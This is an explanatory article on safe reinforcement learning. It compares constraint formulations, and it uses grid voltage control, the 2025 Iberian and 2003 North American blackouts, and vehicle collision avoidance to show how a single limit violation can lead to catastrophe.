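# Reinforcement learning safety in autonomous driving, robotics and power systems: why a single violation can be catastrophic

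## What counts as a safety violation in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trial and error. The program acts, observes the result, receives a numerical score called a reward, and over many attempts comes to prefer the actions that score well. Much of the early success came in games, but researchers now apply the same method to power grids, cars and robots, where a bad action can break a machine or injure someone. A subfield called safe reinforcement learning addresses this problem. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define its goal as collecting as much reward as possible while satisfying safety constraints, both in training and in deployment.

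Researchers mean different things by satisfying a constraint. Some accept a few breaches as long as the average stays low. Others accept none, arguing that a single breach in a physical system may cause a disaster. Whether this is true depends partly on facts about grids, cars and robots, and partly on what "violation" means.

### A controller that sets generator voltage

The lines of a power grid meet at nodes called buses, and the voltage at each bus should stay close to its nominal value. Engineers express this voltage "per unit", as a fraction of the nominal value, so 1.05 is 5% above nominal. Each generator has a regulator that holds its voltage at a set point, which also affects the voltage at nearby buses. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program named Grid Mind to choose these set points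 and tested it on a simulated network, the IEEE 14-bus system.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) details the set-up, which illustrates most of the basic vocabulary. The *state* is the condition of the grid at one moment, which Grid Mind observes as a list of bus voltages. An *action* is a full set of generator set points, each taken from five permitted values. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the controller picks an action from what it observes. The controller receives a *reward* after each action, which is +100 if every bus lies between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit, −50 if any bus lies outside that band but between 0.8 and 1.25, and −100 if any bus lies further out. An *episode* is one complete run of the task. Here it ends when every bus is inside the band, when the simulator cannot solve the power flows, or when the controller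 has used all its allotted actions.

The controller starts with no information about which set points work, so it has to try some whose outcomes are uncertain. This is called *exploration*. Grid Mind explored in offline simulation, so a voltage of 1.3 per unit during training damaged no equipment.

A reward of this kind penalizes a bad voltage but doesn't rule it out, which matters when the reward includes other terms. In *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for grid control, controllers earn reward by cutting the power lost in the network, which often pushes voltages towards the edge of the allowed band. If safety were only another term in that reward, a controller could accept a little overvoltage to reduce losses. Designers who want to prevent this make safety a separate condition.

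### The constraint

Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, write the condition as

$$c(s,a,s') \le \bar{c}$$

where $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next state, $c$ a function that puts a number on how unsafe the transition is, and $\bar{c}$ the highest number allowed. For the voltage controller, $c$ could be the largest distance of any bus from 1.0 after the action, with $\bar{c} = 0.05$. A bus at 0.93 then gives $c = 0.07$, and that step is a violation.

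The formula includes the next state because the outcome depends on more than the controller's action. A set point that is fine at steady demand may leave the voltage at a distant bus too low if a factory switches on a minute later. Shi and colleagues therefore call an action unsafe if it has a non-zero probability of producing a transition over the limit, even when that transition does not occur.

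People choose the limit and what $c$ measures. *PowerZooJax* sets the voltage band at 0.94 to 1.06, so a bus at 1.055 violates Grid Mind's limits but not PowerZooJax's. Its cost is the number of buses outside the band, so a bus at 1.07 counts the same as one at 1.30. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) limits the voltage set points to between 0.95 and 1.05, but this alone does not keep a bus at the far end of a long line within that range.

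### Three forms of the requirement

The same function $c$ can be used in quite different requirements. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven, and three are enough to show the range. Let $v_t$ equal 1 if step $t$ is a violation and 0 otherwise.

An *expected-cost constraint* limits the average total over an episode:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t v_t\Big] \le d$$

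Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the episodes that the policy $\pi$ could produce, $d$ is the permitted total, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later steps count for less. The sum can also use another quantity, such as the number of buses outside the band. A *constrained Markov decision process*, the standard model in the field, is the problem of maximising reward subject to limits like this one.

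A *limit on the probability of violation* concerns whether an episode contains any violation at all:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big(v_t = 1 \text{ for some } t\big) \le \delta$$

A *hard constraint* allows no exceptions:

$$c(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \le \bar{c} \quad \text{for every } t$$

In an invented example, two voltage controllers each run for five days and make a decision every half-hour, so each day is an episode of 48 steps. The limits are an average of one violation a day, without discounting, and a 25% chance of any violation in a day.

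| Controller | Violations on days 1 to 5 | Average per day (limit 1) | Days with a violation (limit 25%) | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0.8, pass | 20%, pass | fail |
| B | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0.8, pass | 80%, fail | fail |

Both controllers satisfy the expected-cost constraint but violate the hard constraint. They differ in the probability of a violation only because A's violations all fall on one day. Five days of data give only a rough estimate of an average or a probability, but a single violation proves that a controller has broken the hard constraint.

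Wachi and colleagues give the inequality that connects the columns: the probability of at least one violation is at most the expected number of violations. This holds because each episode with a violation adds 1 to the count of bad episodes and at least 1 to the count of violations. For controller B, both figures are 0.8, because no day has more than one violation. For controller A, the probability is 0.2 and the expected number is 0.8. A limit below 1 on the expected number therefore also limits the probability, but a limit of 1 or more does not restrict the probability. If the limit is zero, the three forms are equivalent, because an average of non-negative numbers can be zero only if violations have probability zero.

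Any daily limit above zero lets violations add up. One a day is 365 a year. Even with a 1% chance of a violation each day, the chance of a whole year without one is $0.99^{365}$, or under 3%, if the days are independent. Discounting loosens the requirement further. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation in the last half-hour of the day counts about 62% as much as one in the first, although it can do just as much damage to a transformer or power line.

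Another of the seven forms limits the *expected* cost at each step separately. It is easy to mistake for a hard constraint, but it permits a breach on some runs if the cost on other runs is low enough to keep the average within the limit.

Papers do not always distinguish constraints that must hold at every step from limits on cumulative cost. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024), most constraints in power systems must hold at every instant, but the review also cites work that relaxes voltage bounds into a discounted total. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) describes the voltage constraints at all energised buses as strict, but its formula allows an expected cumulative cost of up to $d_c$. Kushwaha and colleagues list voltage limits, minimum distances between vehicles and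 maximum torques in robots as conditions that must hold at every step, but most of their survey assumes limits on expected cost, for which the theory is better developed.

### Violation, non-viable state, failure and harm

A violation is any time step in which the system exceeds a limit, whether or not the system can recover. In the standard data for the 14-bus network, three generators start above the voltage limit of 1.05 per unit, and a Grid Mind episode ends as soon as all bus voltages are within the allowed band. The controller's task is to correct violations, so training it would be pointless if every violation were irreversible.

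A state can also be hopeless before anything has crossed a limit. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) illustrates this with a toy spaceship that has five possible states. State 5 is the crash. In states 1, 2 and 3 some action is always available that keeps the ship from ever crashing. In state 4 the ship has not crashed, but it will, whatever the controller does. State 4 is *non-viable*, and the *viable* states 1 to 3 together form what control theorists call the viability kernel. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the kernel through the lowest probability of ever violating the constraint that any policy can achieve. In the notation above:

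$$V^*(s) = \inf_\pi \, \mathbb{P}_\pi\big(v_t = 1 \text{ for some } t \ge 0 \mid s_0 = s\big)$$

A state is viable if $V^*(s) = 0$. The voltage controller would be in a non-viable state if every generator were already at its highest permitted set point and demand kept rising. Every bus might still be above 0.95, but no action would keep the weakest one there.

Checking only the current step is therefore not enough, as *Safe Value Functions* (2021) explains. Shi and colleagues give an example in which an action satisfies the constraint at step 3 but leads to an unsafe state at step 5 whatever the controller does at step 4. The decisive mistake is the action that leaves the viability kernel, and the violation may come many steps later. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) uses the term "critical set" for the actions that lead from a viable state out of the kernel.

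A *failure* is an event from which the controller cannot recover. *Safe Value Functions* models failure as an absorbing set of states, which the system never leaves once it enters. Kushwaha and colleagues note that researchers often model blackouts this way.

*Harm* is injury to people or damage to equipment, and it does not automatically follow from any of the other three. For example, a simulated blackout harms nobody. A controller can also cause harm without committing a violation if nobody specified the relevant limit. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) observe in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that the people in charge of a system often take its safety constraints for granted and never specify them.

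Some definitions treat a violation and a failure as the same event. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, defines safety as staying out of a set of failure states. If failure is also irreversible, a single violation is catastrophic more or less by definition. But if the violation is a bus voltage of 1.06 per unit, calling it catastrophic is a claim about physics that can be false. That claim needs an explanation of how the voltage leads to a failure and what normally prevents it.

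### During training, after it, or both

A safety requirement must also specify the period in which it applies. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) divides methods for constraints that must hold at every step into two groups. In the first, safety after convergence, only the final policy has to satisfy the constraint. In the second, safety during training, every intermediate policy has to satisfy it too.

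A controller like Grid Mind, which makes its mistakes in a simulator, only needs to be safe after convergence, but one that learns on the real system must also satisfy its constraints while it learns. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that many real systems have no good simulator and no separate training environment, so exploratory actions have the same consequences as any others. Old operating records are of limited help because violations are likely to be very rare in them, so a program that learns from them sees few examples of what it should avoid. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend counting violations of each constraint separately, during training as well as afterwards, alongside any overall total.

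The most demanding requirement is a hard constraint that applies during training. The agent explores by taking actions with uncertain outcomes, but a hard constraint rules out any action that might exceed the limit.

### Blackout, crash and damaged machine

Shi and colleagues designed their algorithm for that combination, and they motivate it with three examples that recur in the field. They write that power systems must avoid blackouts, that autonomous driving must avoid improper operations that could cause "dangerous states, e.g., crashing", and that in robotics "even a single bad action could damage the machines". Each example gets one sentence and two citations. Their paper is mathematical theory, and they assert that a violation can end in disaster without examining how.

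The works they cite do little to fill the gap. Of the two cited for blackouts, *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) studies bandits, a simpler kind of learning problem in which actions do not change the state. Its introduction mentions programs that manage electricity demand and must respect the grid's operational constraints, and it calls its own model "certainly an abstraction" of such systems. The other, *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control*, proves a voltage stability guarantee for distribution grids and tests the method in case studies.

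For driving, Shi and colleagues cite a general handbook and *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021), which states that "even one unsafe action may lead to catastrophic results" and gives the self-driving car as an example. Its experiments are numerical simulations. For robotics, one of the two references is *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016). It also states that a single unsafe action may cause a system failure, and it demonstrates its method on digital terrain models, which serve as a map for a rover to explore.

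None of these introductions describes an accident. The claim that a single violation can be catastrophic may still be right in all three fields, but the examples differ in kind. A blackout is a failure, and damage to a machine is harm, possibly from a single command. The phrase about driving covers both a crash and the dangerous state before it, from which a driver might still recover.

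## How does crossing a grid limit turn into a blackout?

A bus voltage can rise slightly above its limit without cutting off anyone's electricity. When a crossed limit leads to a blackout, it usually does so through protective equipment, which disconnects lines and power plants before they are damaged. Each disconnection changes the flows and voltages elsewhere, which can push other equipment past its own limits. Engineers call this chain a *cascading failure*. Cascading failures blacked out Spain and Portugal in April 2025 and much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario in August 2003. Neither involved reinforcement learning, but the same physics would apply to a grid with a learned controller.

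### Frequency, line ratings, voltage and relays

Alternating current has a *frequency* of 50 cycles per second (50 Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. The large generators in a connected grid turn in step with this frequency, or in *synchronism*. The frequency falls when customers use more power than the generators supply and rises when they use less. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official report on the 2003 blackout, large deviations can cause vibrations that damage turbine blades. If the frequency drops very low, automatic *load shedding* disconnects blocks of customers to save the rest of the system.

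Every power line has a rating, which is the most power it should carry, and many have a higher rating for emergencies. Current heats the line, which makes the metal stretch and the line sag. If it sags too close to a tree, it can short-circuit. Operators cannot easily choose which line power takes, because it spreads over all available paths, with more flowing where impedance (opposition to alternating current) is lower. To relieve an overloaded line, they mostly change how much each power plant generates.

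Voltage depends on *reactive power*. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) describes this as energy that flows back and forth as coils and capacitors store and release it twice in every cycle. It does no useful work on average, but it affects the voltage. By convention, coils consume reactive power and lower the voltage, while capacitors produce it and raise the voltage. Engineers measure it in MVAr, the counterpart of megawatts. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so a region with high voltage needs nearby equipment that can absorb it.

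A transmission line acts as a coil and a capacitor at once. Its net consumption is roughly

$$Q_{\text{line}} \approx X I^2 - B V^2$$

where $I$ is the current, $V$ the voltage, and $X$ and $B$ are constants of the line. The voltage stays nearly constant, so the second term does too, while the first grows with the square of the current. A heavily loaded line therefore pulls the voltage down and a lightly loaded one pushes it up. Anything that reduces the flow on a long line, including a power plant shutting down at one end, tends to raise the voltage.

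A *protection relay* automatically disconnects equipment when a measured value passes a set threshold. Engineers say that the relay, or the equipment, *trips*. *The Race between Protection and Control* (Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026) describes how a typical overvoltage relay works. When the voltage reaches the "pickup" level, a timer starts. If the voltage drops below a reset level before the timer runs out, the plant stays connected. Otherwise the plant trips, even if the grid badly needs it at that moment, because the relay is there to protect one plant.

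### Three lines and the N-1 criterion

Suppose three identical lines carry equal shares of the power from a group of generators to a city. Each line is rated at 100 MW, and a relay disconnects any line that carries more. Real relays usually allow some extra load or time.

At a total of 180 MW, each of the three lines carries 60 MW. If lightning knocks one out, the other two carry 90 MW each and the city keeps its full supply. At 240 MW, each line carries 80 MW, still comfortably within its rating, but losing one now puts 120 MW on each of the others. This overloads them, so their relays disconnect them and the city loses its whole supply.

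A constraint on the present flows cannot tell these two cases apart, since both satisfy it. Grid operators therefore use the *N-1 criterion*, which requires the system to stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. In the notation of the previous section, with $s^{(k)}$ for the state just after the loss of element $k$ and $c$ applied to that state, the condition is

$$\max_k \, c\big(s^{(k)}\big) \le \bar{c}$$

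For $n$ equal lines of rating $R$, this limits the total to $(n-1)R$. With three lines the limit is 200 MW instead of 300 MW, so a third of the capacity stays unused in normal operation. With ten lines, a tenth would stay unused. Leaving capacity unused raises the cost of power, so a controller rewarded for delivering cheap power can increase its reward by using it.

If a line can fail at any moment, 240 MW is already a non-viable state, because no action after the failure can prevent an overload. Whether the overload becomes a blackout depends on whether the generators can cut enough output before the relays trip. If the relays took ten minutes to trip and the generators could cut 40 MW in five, the city would keep most of its supply.

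The criterion covers one loss at a time. After the failure at 180 MW, the two surviving lines are within their ratings, but a second failure would put all 180 MW on the last line. Operators have to cut the total to 100 MW before that happens, and sometimes they do not have time. In ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), an expert panel describes how a broken wire tripped a 400 kV line. A couple of minutes later, generation in one part of the system fell unexpectedly, and overloads began to grow in the transmission grid.

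### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the blackout as the most severe in Europe in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage. ENTSO-E is the association of Europe's transmission system operators, the companies that run the high-voltage grid, and its 49-member panel published the report in March 2026. About 55 million people lost power, according to Bialek.

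It was a mild, sunny Monday. Wind and solar plants, many of them in the south-west, supplied about 70% of Spain's generation, and the country was exporting up to 5 GW. Bialek counts ten conventional plants available to control the voltage, and EPRI, an electricity research institute, found that Spain had scheduled fewer voltage-controlling units than on any other day recorded in 2025. One unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. Another unit replaced it overnight, but in the morning the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, concluded from its security assessments that it needed no replacement for the rest of the day (Gouverneur, 2025, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*).

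At 12:03 power, voltage and frequency began to oscillate at 0.63 Hz, which investigators traced to the power electronics of a plant in southern Spain. The oscillation lasted about five minutes. At 12:19 a slower one began, at about 0.2 Hz, in which Iberian generators swung against those at the far end of the European grid. The control rooms followed their standard response by switching lines back in, reducing exports to France, and setting the direct-current link to France to carry constant power. Operators also disconnected some *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the swings.

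These steps stopped the oscillations and raised the voltage. The reconnected lines added capacitance, lower exports reduced the current on the lines, and the disconnected reactors no longer absorbed reactive power. By 12:32 the oscillations had stopped and the voltage on the 400 kV network was below 420 kV, within every applicable limit.

Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Another 208 MW of smaller wind and solar units disconnected or ramped down for reasons that the panel could not determine. Net demand on the local networks grew by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar systems were switching themselves off. Then came three groups of trips:

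| Time | Place | Generation lost | Voltage on the 400 kV side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Granada | 355 MW | 417.9 kV |
| 12:33:16 | Badajoz, two substations | 727 MW | about 430 to 435 kV |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville, Cáceres | 928 MW | rose past 435 kV |

By this point Spain had lost more than 2.5 GW, counting the smaller units and the extra demand. From 12:33:18 the voltage in the south rose sharply and generators tripped in quick succession. The frequency fell, and at 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the link to Morocco tripped at 12:33:20.473, the alternating-current lines to France at 12:33:21.535, and the direct-current link at 12:33:23.960. Until it tripped, the direct-current link was still exporting its constant amount from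 a system that was short of power.

Load shedding started at 12:33:19, as designed, but it could not help. It cuts demand when generation is short, and here generation was short because the voltage was too high. The customers it disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, and disconnecting them also reduced the load on the lines, so the voltage rose further. However, Bialek notes that the investigation found the system would have collapsed even if load shedding had been blocked.

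Portugal had its full grid back after about 12 hours and Spain after about 16. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that attempts to restart the grid from local plants failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, which then had to wait for power from neighbouring zones. During the blackout, rail services, traffic signals and telecommunications failed across much of the peninsula.

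### How each trip caused the next

Many of the plants that tripped had been absorbing reactive power, which held the voltage down. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, cite the panel's figures for the Granada connection, which was delivering 355 MW and absorbing 165 MVAr just before it tripped. Losing the 355 MW lowered the frequency a little, and losing the 165 MVAr of absorption raised the voltage at nearby plants, some of which were already close to their own thresholds.

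Albustami and Taha write the condition for the next trip as a ratio. If plant $j$ trips while absorbing $Q_j$, the relay at plant $i$ picks up immediately when

$$\frac{S_{ij}\,Q_j}{n_i\,h_i} \ge 1$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the voltage rise near plant $i$ for each MVAr of absorption lost at $j$, $n_i$ is the ratio of the transformer between the grid and the relay, and $h_i$ is the margin left before the relay's threshold. A plant is more likely to trip if the lost absorption was large or close by, or if its margin was small.

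An invented example shows how this spreads. Three plants each absorb 165 MVAr, and their relays trip without delay at 1.10 per unit. Every 100 MVAr of lost absorption raises the voltage at the other plants by 0.01 per unit, and $n_i = 1$. When plant A trips, the voltage at the other two rises by 0.0165. Plant B was at 1.09, so it trips too. Plant C was at 1.07, a margin almost twice the size of that rise, so it survives the loss of A. But the loss of B adds another 0.0165, which takes C to 1.103 and trips it.

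Spanish rules made this loop stronger. They required renewable plants to run at a *fixed power factor*, with reactive power in constant proportion to active power. A plant that reduced its output therefore also absorbed less reactive power, however high the voltage was. Albustami and Taha estimate that the 500 MW reduction after 12:32 removed about 100 MVAr of absorption before any of the large trips. In Portugal, according to Bialek, renewable plants above 1 MW help control the voltage. Portugal had no voltage problem of its own that day, and no plant there tripped before 12:33:18.

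### What complicates the story

When the first large trip occurred, the grid voltage at Granada was 417.9 kV, below both Spain's limit of 435 kV and the 420 kV limit used elsewhere in Europe. The sequence of events therefore does not support the explanation that the grid collapsed because its voltage exceeded the limit.

The relay at Granada measured the voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, the 220 kV side, which depends on the transformer's ratio as well as on the grid. Many transformers can adjust their ratio, but Albustami and Taha give a typical delay of 30 to 120 seconds per step, so the ratio stays the same during a fast voltage rise. If it was set for an earlier, lower grid voltage, the voltage on the plant's side can pass the relay's threshold while the voltage on the grid's side still looks acceptable. Control rooms often have no measurement from the plant's side.

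The record for Badajoz is less clear. Bialek writes that transmission voltages stayed below 435 kV until 12:33:18. One instrument recorded 435.4 kV at the first Badajoz trip, but the panel warned that the trip may already have affected this reading. Gouverneur lists the last control-room readings at the second event as 429.9 to 434.0 kV. Either way, the voltage was at or just under the limit, and it rose clearly above the limit during the trips.

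Some plants also tripped when the rules required them to stay connected. The panel found overvoltage thresholds set below the required values, and relays that acted instantly where a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. Digital Substation, a trade site, reports at least ten trips that broke the requirements. It is hard to say how much these settings contributed because, according to Bialek, the panel could not establish the cause of most trips in the third group.

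Better settings would not have added much margin. Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. At the highest permitted voltage, some generators therefore had a margin of 5 kV, about 1% of the nominal voltage, before they were allowed to disconnect, and others had none. The panel recommended that Spain keep to the harmonised European range of 380 to 420 kV.

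The operators' N-1 calculations gave no warning either. According to Digital Substation, they showed the system as secure throughout the morning. Albustami and Taha explain that the standard check computes flows and transmission voltages once the system has settled after a loss, and leaves out the thresholds of relays inside the plants. In the three-line example, this would be like testing the loss of each line without including the relays on the other two. The overvoltage also didn't count on the official scale for grading incidents. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), which reproduces part of the panel's report, states that the voltage in Spain was above 1.1 per unit for 16 seconds, while the scale counts only excursions longer than 30 seconds.

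Spain had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage further, but only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had to switch the rest by hand, and the panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Albustami and colleagues assume in their simulations that a manually switched reactor takes 30 seconds to act. With that delay, an operator who responded at the moment of the Granada trip would have connected the reactor at 12:33:27, three seconds after the last link to France was lost. Bialek notes that about half of the shunt reactors in France can connect automatically.

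Who should have provided faster control is in dispute. Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that static devices such as reactors cannot replace the dynamic control that certain generators had a duty to provide. The panel found that several large conventional generators matched their reference for reactive power less than 75% of the time. It did not decide whether they had broken the rules, which included little about how fast generators had to respond. In April 2026 the Spanish regulator opened proceedings against both Red Eléctrica and the large power companies. Bialek argues that the underlying fault was institutional, because Spain added renewable plants faster than it changed how it ran the grid.

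The ENTSO-E panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade in Spain. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that even much higher inertia would not have prevented the loss of synchronism. Some commentators had blamed a lack of inertia because solar plants lack the heavy rotating parts of conventional generators, whose inertia slows any change in frequency. Another ENTSO-E panel has since attributed a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage as well, Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026.

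### North America, 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout cut off more power and lasted longer. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimates that it affected an area with 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

The Task Force describes the afternoon of the 2003 blackout as starting with normal conditions in northern Ohio, which then became abnormal but potentially still manageable. The turning point came at 16:05:57, when the 345 kV Sammis-Star line tripped. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a review by the North American Electric Reliability Council, concludes that the installed protection and controls could hardly have stopped the cascade of line and generator outages after that moment. People still had time to act before it, but the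 review lists poor operator training and a lack of tools for seeing the condition of the system among the deficiencies.

Poor vegetation management is on the same list of causes. A line's rating assumes that the space below the line is clear. If a tree grows into that space, the line can short-circuit even when its flow is within the rating. As with the 435 kV limit in Spain, the limit shown in the control room is then no longer the point at which the equipment disconnects.

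### Requirements for a learning controller

A controller for such a system needs to stay far enough from the limit that a failure won't push the system past it. In the three-line example, a program that counts overloaded lines counts none at 240 MW until a line fails. Its cost function would have to use the flows after the worst single line failure. The rewards for voltage control have a similar weakness. Grid Mind's penalty was the same for a bus at 1.06 per unit as for one at 1.20. On the Spanish grid, plants may disconnect at roughly 1.09 to 1.10 per unit, which is between those two voltages.

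How quickly the controller must react depends on the relays. In the Iberian case, 19 seconds passed between the Granada and Badajoz trips, and another group tripped within about a second after that. Albustami and colleagues simulated whether a response could prevent such trips in time. On a test network with 39 buses, disconnecting a load pushed one plant's voltage above its relay's pickup level. With a relay delay of 0.16 seconds and no response, the plant tripped and nine more followed. When other controls made the plants absorb another 48 MVAr, starting after 0.1 seconds, the relay reset 28 milliseconds before its timer ran out and no plant tripped. Across 108 such events on four test systems, the calculated responses prevented every trip within the two-second window, while 1,363 trips occurred without them. These results assume that relays reset as soon as the voltage falls below pickup.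 A reset level only 2% below pickup can change the necessary reserve as much as the relay's delay does.

No response came in time for some of the fastest relays. With relay delays of 20 milliseconds or less, each test system had between 6 and 15 combinations of relay and event for which only action taken beforehand could work. A learned controller that chooses new set points every few minutes is far too slow to respond in time. It can still be useful if it keeps enough reactive power in reserve, in the right places, for fast automatic devices to use. Its safety constraint would then apply to the reserve as well as to the voltage.

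The controller also has to anticipate what other controllers will do. In April 2025, operators damped the oscillations but used up voltage margin doing so. Load shedding responded correctly to the frequency but raised the voltage. Rooftop systems that no control room could observe switched themselves off. In a simulator without relays, the failure of one of the three lines at 240 MW would produce two overloads of 20%, perhaps a small penalty, and a city that still has power. A program trained there could wrongly learn that the risk is worth taking.

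Finally, the limits have to match the physics, and a learning algorithm can't check whether they do from its own record of violations. An algorithm constrained only to keep Spain's transmission voltages below 435 kV would have recorded no violation on 28 April until less than eight seconds before the last link to France tripped. By the time of that first violation, the Granada plants had been disconnected for 19 seconds.

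## When is a car in danger before it has hit anything?

A car can be in its lane, under the speed limit and touching nothing when a crash is already certain. Roboticists call this an *inevitable collision state*. *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defines it as a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows. Like state 4 of the toy spaceship, it is a non-viable state, and here the failure is a collision.

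*The region of inevitable collision*, a section of LaValle's textbook on planning, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall two metres away, which has not hit the wall but can no longer avoid it. At low speeds, almost the only states in which a collision is inevitable are the collisions themselves, but the set of such states grows dramatically as the speed rises.

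### Stopping distance

A car that travels at speed $v$, needs a time $\rho$ before its brakes act, and then slows at a constant rate $b$ stops within

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and maximum braking of 8 m/s², a car travels 10 m before the brakes act and another 25 m while braking, so it needs 35 m to stop. Suppose an obstacle appears 30 m ahead and there is no room to steer around it. The car has 20 m left when the brakes act, so even with maximum braking it hits the obstacle at $\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 8 \times 20} \approx 8.9$ m/s, or 32 km/h.

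| Distance when the obstacle appears | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 35 m | 0 |
| 34 m | 4.0 m/s |
| 30 m | 8.9 m/s |
| 25 m | 12.6 m/s |
| 10 m | 20 m/s |

At 20 m/s, the car closes the distance from 35 m to 30 m in a quarter of a second. A controller that chooses an action ten times a second makes two or three choices in that time, and if it doesn't brake at any of them, an avoidable crash becomes unavoidable. With only 30 m of visible road, 20 m/s was already too fast. The car would have stopped in time at 18 m/s, and at 10 m/s it would have needed only 11 m to stop.

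Braking is still worthwhile when a collision is inevitable. In the 30 m case, it removes 80% of the car's kinetic energy before impact. A controller that treats all states where a collision is inevitable as equally bad would not rank braking above other actions.

The calculation is harder when the obstacles move, because whether a collision is already unavoidable then depends on what other people do next. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* states that safety cannot be ensured forever in general, but ensures it in two special cases. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues found it impractical to avoid every state in which a collision is unavoidable, because a robot in a crowd would have to stop and wait too often. They instead estimate the probability of a collision and accept a certain level of it. In the first section's terms,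 they replace a hard constraint with a limit on the probability of violation.

### A safe following distance

Another approach keeps the hard rule but limits how badly other drivers are assumed to behave. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call their version Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. They worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology. Their simplest rule sets the smallest safe gap between a car and the one it follows:

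$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+$$

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- $\rho$ is the response time of the rear car.
- $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ is the most that the rear car may accelerate during the response time.
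- $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ is the least that the rear car will brake afterwards.
- $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ is the hardest braking that the rear car assumes of the front car.
- $[x]_+$ means $x$, or zero if $x$ is negative.

The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, if it speeds up until it detects the problem and then brakes only as hard as it must. The last term is the distance the front car covers in an emergency stop.

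One car is following another, both at 20 m/s. The rear car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 5 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car travels $10 + 0.25 + 44.1 = 54.35$ m before stopping and the front car travels 25 m, so the minimum safe gap is 29.35 m.

If the gap is smaller than this, RSS calls the situation dangerous. The rear car must then brake, after its response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds a computer-checked proof that no collisions occur in the model for motion along the lane.

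In a dangerous state, a collision is possible but not inevitable. At a gap of 20 m, for example, nothing happens as long as the front car keeps driving. Dangerous states and inevitable collision states differ in $V^*(s)$, which the first section defined as the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve. It equals 1 in an inevitable collision state. In a dangerous following position it lies between 0 and 1, depending on how likely the driver ahead is to brake hard. On a busy road it may never be exactly 0, which would mean that no state is viable.

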